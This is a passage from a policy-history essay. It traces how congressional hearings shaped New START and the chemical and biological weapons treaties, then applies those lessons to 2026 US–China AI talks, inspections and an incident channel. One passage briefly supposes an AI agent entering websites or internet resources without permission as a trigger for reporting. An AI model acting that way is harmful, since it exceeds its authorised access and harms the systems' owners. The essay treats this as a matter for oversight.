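Some senators, however, credited the committees. In the Congressional Record (2010), Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican who supported New START, thanked the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee for an "accommodating process" and for the amendments on missile defense and modernization. In another entry in the Congressional Record (2010), a senator described attending seven Armed Services hearings while deciding on the treaty. Senators have reasons to present their votes as the result of careful study, but Isakson pointed to specific changes. Most likely, the hearings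 showed the White House which assurances could win Republican votes, and Obama then decided how much to give.

Neither Obama nor Congress delivered all of it. For 2012 Obama requested $7.6 billion for the weapons program, and Congress approved about $7.2 billion. In 2013 his administration cancelled the fourth phase of the European missile defense. A senator complained in the Congressional Record (2011), weeks after the vote, that Russia's law approving New START showed a different understanding of several provisions. American testimony could settle the US interpretation of the treaty but not Russia's. Russia stopped taking part in some of the treaty's verification in 2023, and New START expired on February 5, 2026. The program to modernize American nuclear weapons continues.

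## Biological and chemical weapons: hearings from 1969 to 2001

Chemical and biological weapons are harder to separate from private business than missiles are, because companies use many of the same ingredients and machines to make pesticides, plastics and vaccines. Congress's early hearings dealt mainly with what the American government was doing, but by the 1990s Congress had to decide whether international inspectors could enter American companies' plants. It would face the same decision with a strict AI treaty.

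### Dead sheep and a White House review

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after an Army jet sprayed nerve agent in a test at nearby Dugway Proving Ground. The Army avoided taking responsibility until a House subcommittee questioned its officials in May 1969. That spring members of Congress also criticized an Army plan to send old chemical weapons across the country by train and dump them in the Atlantic. In July nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa and injured more than 20 people.

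Congress responded with a law that restricted the transport and open-air testing of chemical and biological agents. The law also required the Pentagon to report to Congress twice a year on its research spending in this field. The reports became annual in 1975, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code (1994).

President Nixon renounced biological weapons six days after that law took effect. The dates help to show how far Congress was responsible.

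| 1969 | In Congress | In the administration |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Senate hearing on chemical and biological warfare | Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asks for a policy review |
| May | House hearings on nerve agent tests and shipments | Henry Kissinger orders the review on May 28 |
| November 18 | A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee opens hearings | The National Security Council discusses the review with Nixon |
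| November 19 | The restrictions become law | |
| November 25 | Nixon briefs selected members over breakfast | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| December | The House subcommittee sits on four more days | |

Laird asked for the review because he expected growing criticism of the weapons programs, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers. He wrote his memo on the day of the Senate hearing published as *Chemical and biological warfare* (U.S. Congress, 1969), so he was probably not reacting to anything said there. But he had just spent 16 years in the House and could guess what its committees would do next. The prospect of hearings therefore seems to have influenced the administration before most of them took place.

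The witness at that Senate hearing, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, also had private access to the White House. He had been Kissinger's colleague, and Wampler reports that he gave Kissinger papers arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use. His private advice may well have mattered more than his testimony.

### What the president's advisers said

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the November 18 meeting. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive biological research. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, said the existing program was cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and might deter an attack. But he admitted that the military felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, questioned the value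 of biological weapons for retaliation because a disease might take two weeks to develop and nobody knew how far it would spread.

Discussion of Congress mainly concerned the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had signed but never ratified. Secretary of State William Rogers mentioned "Congressional pressure" to resubmit the protocol to the Senate. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted a plan for dealing with legislators and the public, and Nixon expected the Armed Services Committee to oppose the new policy.

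The administration had first planned the meeting for November 12, so the House hearings that opened on November 18 can't have prompted it. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, also pressed for a decision, warning Kissinger that his delegation would be in difficulty without a settled policy, according to the document list in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

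The strongest reason not to give Congress most of the credit is that Nixon kept chemical weapons, which had killed the sheep and leaked on Okinawa. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two programs separately. Laird had asked for this because he feared that public disgust at germ weapons would force him to give up chemical weapons too. Congress helped bring about the review and probably hastened it, but Nixon gave up biological weapons because the government's experts thought them nearly useless.

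Congress had more influence over chemical weapons than biological ones. Mauroni complains that members kept lumping the two together, which held back the Army's plans to modernize its chemical stocks.

### An admiral on tear gas and herbicides

Clement Zablocki, a Wisconsin Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee that began its work on the day of Nixon's meeting. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chemical-biological warfare* (1969) covers six days of testimony, four of them after Nixon's announcement. The announcement had largely settled the question of germ weapons, so Zablocki could concentrate on tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam and Nixon had not renounced.

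Rear Admiral William Lemos defended the use of tear gas and herbicides. He said tear gas reduced casualties and let rescue teams reach downed airmen, while herbicides exposed ambush sites. In one area, he said, three brigades could do the work of seven after the leaves were gone. Zablocki told him that he had "given all the good side of it" and asked about mistakes. Lemos acknowledged a few, and under further questioning agreed that 2,4,5-T, an ingredient of the herbicide Agent Orange, was potentially the most dangerous to people. Zablocki said he had thought the Pentagon had decided to stop using it, but Lemos replied that he knew of no such decision, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee record.

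The Pentagon suspended use of Agent Orange the following April. The subcommittee deserves some credit for keeping attention on the subject, since Zablocki (1970) told one witness that demand for the printed hearings had been unusually large. But Lemos cited a laboratory study in which 2,4,5-T had caused deformities in unborn mice, and the Pentagon would have found that study hard to ignore even without the hearings.

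### Four years of delay, then 90–0

Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate in August 1970. His officials claimed that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, although the UN General Assembly had voted 80–3 that it did. Wampler writes that Kissinger had advised Nixon to tell senators about the administration's interpretation but to leave it out of the resolution of ratification and the documents sent to other countries, so as not to invite opposition.

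The approaching hearings gave officials a reason to have good news to announce. Irwin (1971), in *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, told Nixon that Rogers might use his opening statement to announce changes of policy. According to a memo written a week later, apparently by Rogers, he planned to tell the Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had stopped destroying crops with herbicides in Vietnam and would carry out a full study of tear gas (*Memo for President Geneva Protocol* (1971)). The government had already made the first decision, so the hearing mostly determined when and how senators heard about it.

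Nixon's reading of the Geneva Protocol did not satisfy the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. After hearings in March 1971, its chairman, J. William Fulbright, asked Nixon to reconsider, and the committee put the treaty aside. It then held up the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans making and keeping biological weapons. Nixon wanted the convention and few senators objected to it, so the delay gave the committee leverage to seek a concession.

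Zablocki held five more days of hearings in May 1974, published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *U.S. Chemical Warfare Policy* (1974). The Senate and the administration reached a compromise that December. Fred Iklé, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Foreign Relations Committee that President Ford would keep the administration's legal reading but give up most of the disputed uses as a matter of policy. American forces would not be the first to use herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and immediately around their bases. They also would not be the first to use tear gas, except defensively and to save lives, such as when rescuing a pilot or controlling rioting prisoners of war.

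Senators asked how long the promise would last. Iklé conceded that a later president could formally change it, but said doing so without the Senate's agreement would be inconsistent with the history of the ratification and very damaging politically. Six days after the hearing, the Senate approved both treaties 90–0. Ford put the promise into Executive Order 11850 in April 1975, and the order is still in force.

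This is one of the clearest cases of a committee changing American policy on how US forces fight. Fulbright's committee succeeded by refusing to act for almost four years, and it used a hearing to put on record what the administration had agreed to. The concession was much easier to make, though, because American combat in Vietnam had ended in 1973, and the Pentagon had little need in 1974 for herbicides that it had called lifesaving in 1969.

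Neither treaty provided for routine inspections. Senators could accept this for biological weapons because the United States had already given up its own, which was all the convention required.

### The toxin the CIA kept

In February 1970, Nixon extended his renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Five years later, a Senate committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, learned while investigating the intelligence agencies that the CIA had not fully complied. The committee devoted its first public hearings, on September 16–18, 1975, to the violation.

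Nathan Gordon, a former head of the CIA's chemistry branch, testified that he had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, without telling his superiors. He thought the president's order applied only to the Defense Department. It had also been unclear whether a toxin was a chemical or a biological weapon, a question White House staff had themselves spent weeks on. The Senate Select Committee's *Intelligence Activities* lists among its exhibits two sheets of paper that were found with the toxin and dated February 18, 1970, four days after the White House press release printed alongside them.

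Richard Helms, then the CIA director, had briefed Nixon at the 1969 meeting and knew the policy well. He testified that he had orally ordered the agency's stocks destroyed, but nobody could produce a written order. Wampler also lists 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus among the forbidden stocks. The committee concentrated on the toxin and a tiny amount of cobra venom, so it is less certain that the CIA still had the anthrax and smallpox in 1975.

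CIA employees found the toxin during an internal search, and the agency's director, William Colby, reported it. The agency was searching because Congress and the press were investigating, and the hearings made officials explain under oath how a presidential order had failed. An inspector from another country would have had almost no chance of finding a few grams in a CIA laboratory. A committee with subpoena power could similarly check whether American agencies and companies were complying with an AI agreement.

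Wampler thinks revelations of this kind probably encouraged the Soviet Union to pursue its own biological weapons, by convincing Soviet officials that the American program had never ended. The revelations can't have been the original cause, because the Soviet Union began secretly expanding its program in the early 1970s, before Church's hearings.

### Chemical companies ask for a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in 1993, goes much further than the 1925 Protocol. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons, and international inspectors check private plants that handle certain chemicals. A member country can also demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another.

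The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly failed in the Senate. The Clinton administration withdrew it from a vote in September 1996, after the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, came out against it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that Iraq, Libya and North Korea would ignore the treaty, that nobody could verify compliance, and that inspectors would steal American companies' secrets. In April 1997 he opened his hearings with three former defense secretaries who opposed the treaty.

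The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the country's industrial chemicals, supported ratification. Its president, Fred Webber, told the committee that the industry had helped to write the inspection rules and could accept them. Companies had advised American negotiators since the 1980s, and in 1989 officials had rehearsed an inspection at a working plant in West Virginia. The rules let a company cover equipment, turn off screens and negotiate which rooms inspectors could enter. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it.

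Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary and drug company executive, told Helms's committee that big companies got along well with big government and could bear regulatory costs that smaller competitors could not. Some smaller manufacturers also testified against the treaty. House Republicans such as Brad Knott made a similar charge in 2026, when AI executives asked for rules. Rumsfeld's concern about costs was reasonable, but the administration expected that most of the roughly 2,000 affected sites would only have to fill in a short form.

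Webber's testimony helped the administration mainly because it made it hard to argue, as Helms had, that opposing the treaty protected the industry, when the industry's largest companies wanted it. Senators could still doubt that the treaty would stop Iraq.

### Twenty-eight conditions

Helms never brought the treaty to a committee vote. It reached the floor under an agreement between the party leaders, after the administration had given him something he had wanted for years, a plan to fold the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department. The administration and Senate Republicans also negotiated 28 conditions. Among them:

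- Inspectors need a search warrant if a company refuses them entry, and for a challenge inspection the government has to show probable cause, as in a criminal case.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- The president may not weaken Executive Order 11850, so Ford's promise on tear gas, once only a policy, gained the protection that senators had asked about in 1974.

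The Senate rejected five more conditions that supporters thought would wreck the treaty, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. On April 24, 1997, it approved the convention 74–26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans in favour. Dole had endorsed the treaty the day before, citing the new conditions. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, supported it after Clinton promised in writing to withdraw if other members used the treaty to spread chemical weapons technology. These late bargains probably decided more votes than the hearings did, but the warrant and sample conditions addressed objections that witnesses and senators had raised for months.

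After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took another 18 months to pass the law needed for inspections. That law also allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. Inspections of private American plants began only in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. An AI treaty could face a similar delay, and the AI industry changes a lot in three years.

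### The inspection protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention still had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an illegal program for years. Negotiators in Geneva began drafting a protocol in 1995 that would add declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

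American drug and biotechnology companies objected to much of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The drug industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), opposed routine visits but could accept investigations if there was evidence of a violation and strict limits on what investigators saw. In Geneva, the Clinton administration raised many of the companies' concerns, along with the Pentagon's worries about its own laboratories. As a result, the 2001 draft had weaker provisions for visits, which left room for critics to argue that it would not catch violators.

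Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, held House subcommittee hearings on the draft in June and July 2001. They came too late to have much influence because, according to newspaper reports in May, an internal review by the Bush administration had already gone against the draft. On July 25 the United States told the other negotiators that it would not support the draft, and the talks collapsed. According to Wampler, the administration's reasons were doubts about verification, the risk to confidential business information and the effect on research into defences against biological weapons.

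The last reason mattered more than the public knew at the time. On September 4 the *New York Times* described secret American experiments, including a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier form of anthrax to study defences against it. Some officials feared that such projects might break the 1972 convention. The government therefore had its own secrets to keep from inspectors, and companies' objections were easier to cite publicly.

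### Why one industry accepted inspectors

Inspectors at a chemical plant mostly check amounts. A chemical weapon that could affect a battle takes tons of material, so inspectors can compare what a plant bought, made and sold, and look for a shortfall. But a biologist can grow a large quantity of germs from a few cells in ordinary fermentation tanks, then clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. Inspections might therefore burden honest drug companies without exposing a dishonest one. The companies also feared false alarms, since investors who heard that inspectors had found suspicious bacteria at a vaccine factory might react before hearing the explanation.

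Chemical and biotechnology companies had different secrets to protect. A maker of bulk chemicals can usually hide its most valuable methods behind a sheet or a locked door, while a biotechnology company's main asset may be a strain of microbe that fits in a test tube. PhRMA's members were used to inspections by the Food and Drug Administration, but they worried about international inspectors, who might come from a competitor's country.

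Incentives mattered at least as much. A country that stayed out of the chemical treaty would lose trade, and chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. The biological protocol offered drug companies little in return for complying. If the biological protocol had carried the trade penalties instead of the chemical treaty, PhRMA might have been more flexible and Webber less enthusiastic.

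AI laboratories resemble drug companies, because their secrets are easy to copy and their equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are more like the Food and Drug Administration than like Chinese inspectors. Advanced chips are more like the chemicals on the convention's lists, because inspectors can count them. Cloud companies and chip designers will therefore probably tolerate inspections of their hardware sooner than laboratories tolerate inspections of their models.

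An AI treaty could also copy the chemical convention's trade rule and let only companies in member countries buy the best chips. American developers would then have a commercial reason to want ratification, and so would Nvidia if China joined. But the United States would then have to let China buy chips that many members of Congress want to withhold, so the trade rule, which helped win the chemical industry's support for the convention, might reduce support for an AI treaty in the Senate.

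The 1997 conditions would need changes as well. The ban on sending samples abroad would suit AI, since agreed tests could run on a company's own machines. The warrant rule fits less well, since a company that turned inspectors away could delete a model's training records while the government sought a warrant. An implementing law could require developers to preserve those records from the start and make destroying them a crime.

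Congress would not have to wait for a treaty to learn the drawbacks of inspections. The West Virginia rehearsal took place four years before the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI company could host a similar trial now, with American officials acting as the foreign inspectors. A committee could then question both sides about what the inspectors verified and which secrets they saw.

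## How hearings reach negotiating positions on AI

Testimony about a trial inspection could also help American negotiators learn which terms senators were likely to reject before offering any to China. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which negotiators bargain with each other while each also has to win approval at home from a legislature or anyone else who can block the deal. He called the agreements that those whose approval is needed would accept a country's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal that both will carry out only if their win-sets overlap.

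### When a demanding Senate helps

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many data center inspections each must accept a year. The United States wants more than China does, but the president would settle for 10. China will accept at most 30. Assume the negotiators split the difference between the lowest number the American side can accept and the highest China can.

| Fewest inspections the Senate will accept | Possible deals | Result |
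|---|---|---|
| No Senate vote needed | 10 to 30 | 20 inspections |
| 20 | 20 to 30 | 25 inspections |
| 35 | None | No agreement |

In the second row the president does better than he would alone, because he can truthfully tell the Chinese that the Senate will reject anything below 20. In the third row he gets nothing, even though both leaders wanted a deal.

A hearing could change the minimum number of inspections the Senate would accept. If an engineer convinced senators that sensors on the chips made 25 inspections as useful as 35, a deal would become possible again, at 27 or 28 inspections. A witness with evidence of hidden data centers might push the minimum back above 30.

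A strict Senate helps the president in negotiations only if Beijing believes what he says about it. Negotiators have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, and a public hearing lets Chinese diplomats check whether the opposition is real. The president must also need the Senate's approval. If he could sign a political commitment instead of a treaty, the Chinese could reasonably refuse to go above 20. Senators who want a treaty more than the president does gain little from their power to reject one, because he can decline to negotiate.

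Xi Jinping must also consider domestic opinion, mainly inside the Communist Party. In September 2026 China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the party's control. An American official thought the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). That fear would make Beijing more willing to accept limits. But Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) includes his comment and an account of the two governments' AI talks in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as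 almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls.

If China demands access to chips in return for an agreement, a president might offer it, but the pending chip bills would let Congress block that concession. Hearings on chip smuggling could therefore affect AI negotiations more than hearings on a treaty do.

### Routes before and after signature

| Route | What Congress could do about AI | Open in December 2026? |
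|---|---|---|
| **Before signature** | | |
| Signals to both governments | Show which terms could pass | Yes |
| Officials' commitments under questioning | Get a negotiator to rule a concession in or out | Yes, if the official testifies |
| Money and reporting requirements | Pay for technical staff, or require reports on the talks | Yes, but Trump could veto the bill |
| Intelligence requests | Ask what Chinese leaders believe about AI risks | Yes, though chairs have more power than the minority |
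| **After signature** | | |
| Conditions on the Senate's consent | Require proof that US agencies can detect cheating | No, because the Senate has no AI treaty before it |
| Implementing law | Make companies do what the government has promised | Partly |
| Oversight | Ask whether both governments are keeping their promises | Yes, but the promises are vague |

Senators disagreed in May about talks with China, and not along party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported a dialogue because he wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted as a partner and expected it to steal intellectual property. In 2023 he had asked witnesses about bringing rogue nations into an international body. Three senators are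 too few to predict a vote, but a president seeking 67 votes couldn't assume that every Democrat would support a deal.

Getting commitments from officials is harder than usual because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Treasury secretaries normally testify to the committees on banking, finance and taxes, whose members have little reason to study how inspectors would verify a limit on AI training. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee can invite him, but it deals more regularly with the State Department.

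The question of implementing law is partly open because the incident channel that the US and China announced in September needs information from private companies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and probably hire technical staff to handle the notifications. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

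Congress would also have to choose a deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report, which is far too slow if an agent is attacking Chinese computers. House Democrats have asked companies to report within 48 hours, which would be better but still slow for a hospital under attack. A committee that wrote a reporting law would in effect be implementing an international agreement that Congress never voted on.

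### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The administration began considering talks with China on AI before most members of Congress asked for them. Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry*, from early May, reported that Bessent was already leading the American side and waiting for Beijing to name his counterpart. People familiar with the discussions described recurring talks on AI models that behaved unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by nonstate actors. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were also exploring an emergency channel because Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, had alarmed both governments.

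Trump flew to Beijing the same week. On May 13, the day before the summit, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained that the administration had not consulted Congress about a possible deal with China. Their statement, *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026), is a partisan account, and minority members might not know what officials had told Republicans privately. It gives the priorities of seven members, including Ro Khanna, and none of them asked for talks on AI safety. They wanted action on trade, Taiwan, fentanyl and human rights. Jill Tokuda and Raja Krishnamoorthi brought up chips and export controls, but only to say that Trump must not bargain them away.

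At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July, officials were planning a September round under Bessent, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. At the time, Triolo expected the talks to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model".

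The most detailed congressional request for diplomacy came on September 18. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, and 28 other House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four aims:

- shared standards and red lines for AI safety;
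- a standing channel for emergencies and for reporting anomalous events;
- action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties;
- dialogue between American and Chinese researchers on safety.

Khanna did not sign the letter. Two days later he asked for more than its signers had, telling CBS News that an agreement with China should be first on the summit's agenda. Besides a ban on self-improving AI, he wanted safeguards to keep people from using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons.

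The Los Angeles Times reported on September 17 that administration officials were still divided over whether to negotiate at all, and that senior officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. But Bessent spent the weekend of September 19–20 working on the incident channel with Chinese officials (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Khanna's shadow hearing on September 23 therefore came after negotiators had taken up the channel, the main item the leaders would announce two days later.

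Berkowitz points out that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. Washington promised another exchange "by November 2026" on "super intelligence", and Beijing promised one "in November 2026" on AI. Trump also ruled out close technical cooperation. According to CBS News, he told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up".

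The November understanding on military decisions followed several earlier steps in the two governments' own diplomacy. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear launches. At the September summit, Xi called for AI development to stay under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported.

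After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the result to CNBC in at least two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and should keep it from acting autonomously in major operations. Later he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

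The first promise would cover a drone's choice of target, but a general could satisfy the second by approving an offensive and leaving every target to software. Neither defines involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. Khanna had raised a similar worry on September 20, when he said a general had given only "pro-forma sign off" to AI-supplied information before a strike on an Iranian school. Because there is no written text, a committee would have to ask officials whether a quick approval like that meets the new commitment.

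On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or enforcement, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit that week he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the guardrails may be modest.

### Comparing requests with results

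| What members asked for in September | What the governments had announced by early December |
|---|---|
| An emergency channel (29 House Democrats) | An incident channel, with no stated triggers |
| Shared standards and red lines (the same) | An expected exchange of testing methods; an unwritten understanding on military decisions |
| Action on third parties (the same) | An aim that Bessent described in May, but no specific undertaking |
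| Talks between researchers (the same) | Talks between officials |
| Consideration of a mutual pause (17 Democratic senators) | Nothing; Trump refused to put on "brakes" |
| A verifiable agreement with a ban on self-improving AI (Khanna) | "Joint guardrails", with no details |

The 29 Democrats got their channel a week after asking for it, but they probably didn't cause it, because officials had been exploring one since early May. Members of Congress and the administration were also reacting to the same events, first Mythos and then the Hugging Face attack. Newspapers had reported the administration's plans by the time the letter went out, so the signers could ask for something they knew was likely. They also made several requests, which gave them a fair chance of seeing one granted.

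The requests that Trump had not already considered were less successful. He accepted neither a pause nor inspections. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow, partly because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. If he is right, more pressure from Congress would not have achieved much.

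John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's Republican chairman, got a result much closer to what he wanted than Khanna did. But Trump had his own reasons to avoid limits, so this doesn't prove that Moolenaar influenced the result either.

Congress is more likely to have influenced the chip restrictions of November 16. The Commerce Department tightened export controls for several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, 12 days after three House chairmen first asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to explain how the company's chips reached China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce was responsible for issuing it. The chairmen's inquiry may have hastened the rule. But officials probably needed more than 12 days to draft it, and Treasury Secretary Bessent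 was already publicly criticizing Commerce over Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation.

Better evidence of influence would be a term that members proposed well before officials took an interest in it. In the early 1980s, for example, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centers for exchanging information to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Senate endorsed the idea in 1984, and the American and Soviet governments agreed to it in 1987. Internal records would also help, especially if they showed officials changing a proposal because of a hearing or abandoning one they expected Congress to attack. Such records on President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons took decades to become public, so nobody can yet rule out that fear of Congress affected what Bessent offered China.

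### What Congress can learn about an unwritten deal

Trump did not need the Senate for any of the 2026 results. A political commitment is enough when the other government will accept one and American agencies can carry it out with their existing powers and money. The president can then ignore the senators who would have blocked a treaty, but he can no longer cite their opposition when bargaining.

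The president still has to tell Congress about many international commitments. In 1969 and 1970, a Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington learned through its hearings that presidents had made secret commitments to several governments. Congress responded in 1972 with the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the executive branch to send it the text of binding international agreements. A defense authorization act passed in December 2022 extended the law to some non-binding instruments.

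The secretary of state's monthly report to Congress must also explain the legal authority for each agreement, and the State Department must publish most unclassified texts within about four months after they take effect. The law also covers a non-binding instrument that officials consider too minor to report once the chair or ranking member of either foreign affairs committee has written to the secretary about it.

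That rule gives the minority unusual power. Meeks could write to Rubio and name the incident channel now, without waiting to become chairman in January. That would remove most of the doubt about whether the department must hand over any document that sets out how the channel works.

The military understanding is harder to reach because the law exempts military and intelligence matters. Meeks could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because the president made the commitment himself and the treasury secretary announced it. Officials could reply that the commitment concerns how the armed forces fight, or that a spoken understanding is not an "instrument." The simplest solution would be to ask the defense secretary at a public hearing what Trump agreed to. The answer would matter politically, but it would not bind a later president in the way the Senate says treaty testimony does, because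 the Senate has not consented to the understanding.

Disclosure also comes too late to stop a commitment, and the act gives Congress no power to reject one. Congress can pass a separate law for that. In 2015, while President Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program, it passed one that gave it time to review the deal and a chance to vote against it. Senate Democrats then blocked the vote. A similar law for AI would let Congress examine the "joint guardrails" before they took effect, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

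Political commitments are easy to undo. During the Iran talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke any deal Congress had not approved. Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018. A similar letter during AI talks might lead Beijing to offer less, because Chinese leaders could not count on American restraint lasting beyond one presidency.

Officials can also let a commitment lapse without renouncing it. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reports that neither the AI channel that began in Geneva in May 2024 nor the State Department's AI post survived the change of administration. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but that they did not seem interested. A law that created and funded permanent staff positions for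 the new channel would make the channel harder to abandon in January 2029.

China can make the channel useless by not answering. Rush Doshi, who led the Biden administration's AI negotiations with Beijing, told Mint that Chinese officials did not answer existing crisis lines after a 2001 mid-air collision or during the 2023 balloon incident. Congress could at least learn early whether the same thing is happening with AI by requiring the State Department to test the line regularly and tell the committees when nobody answers.
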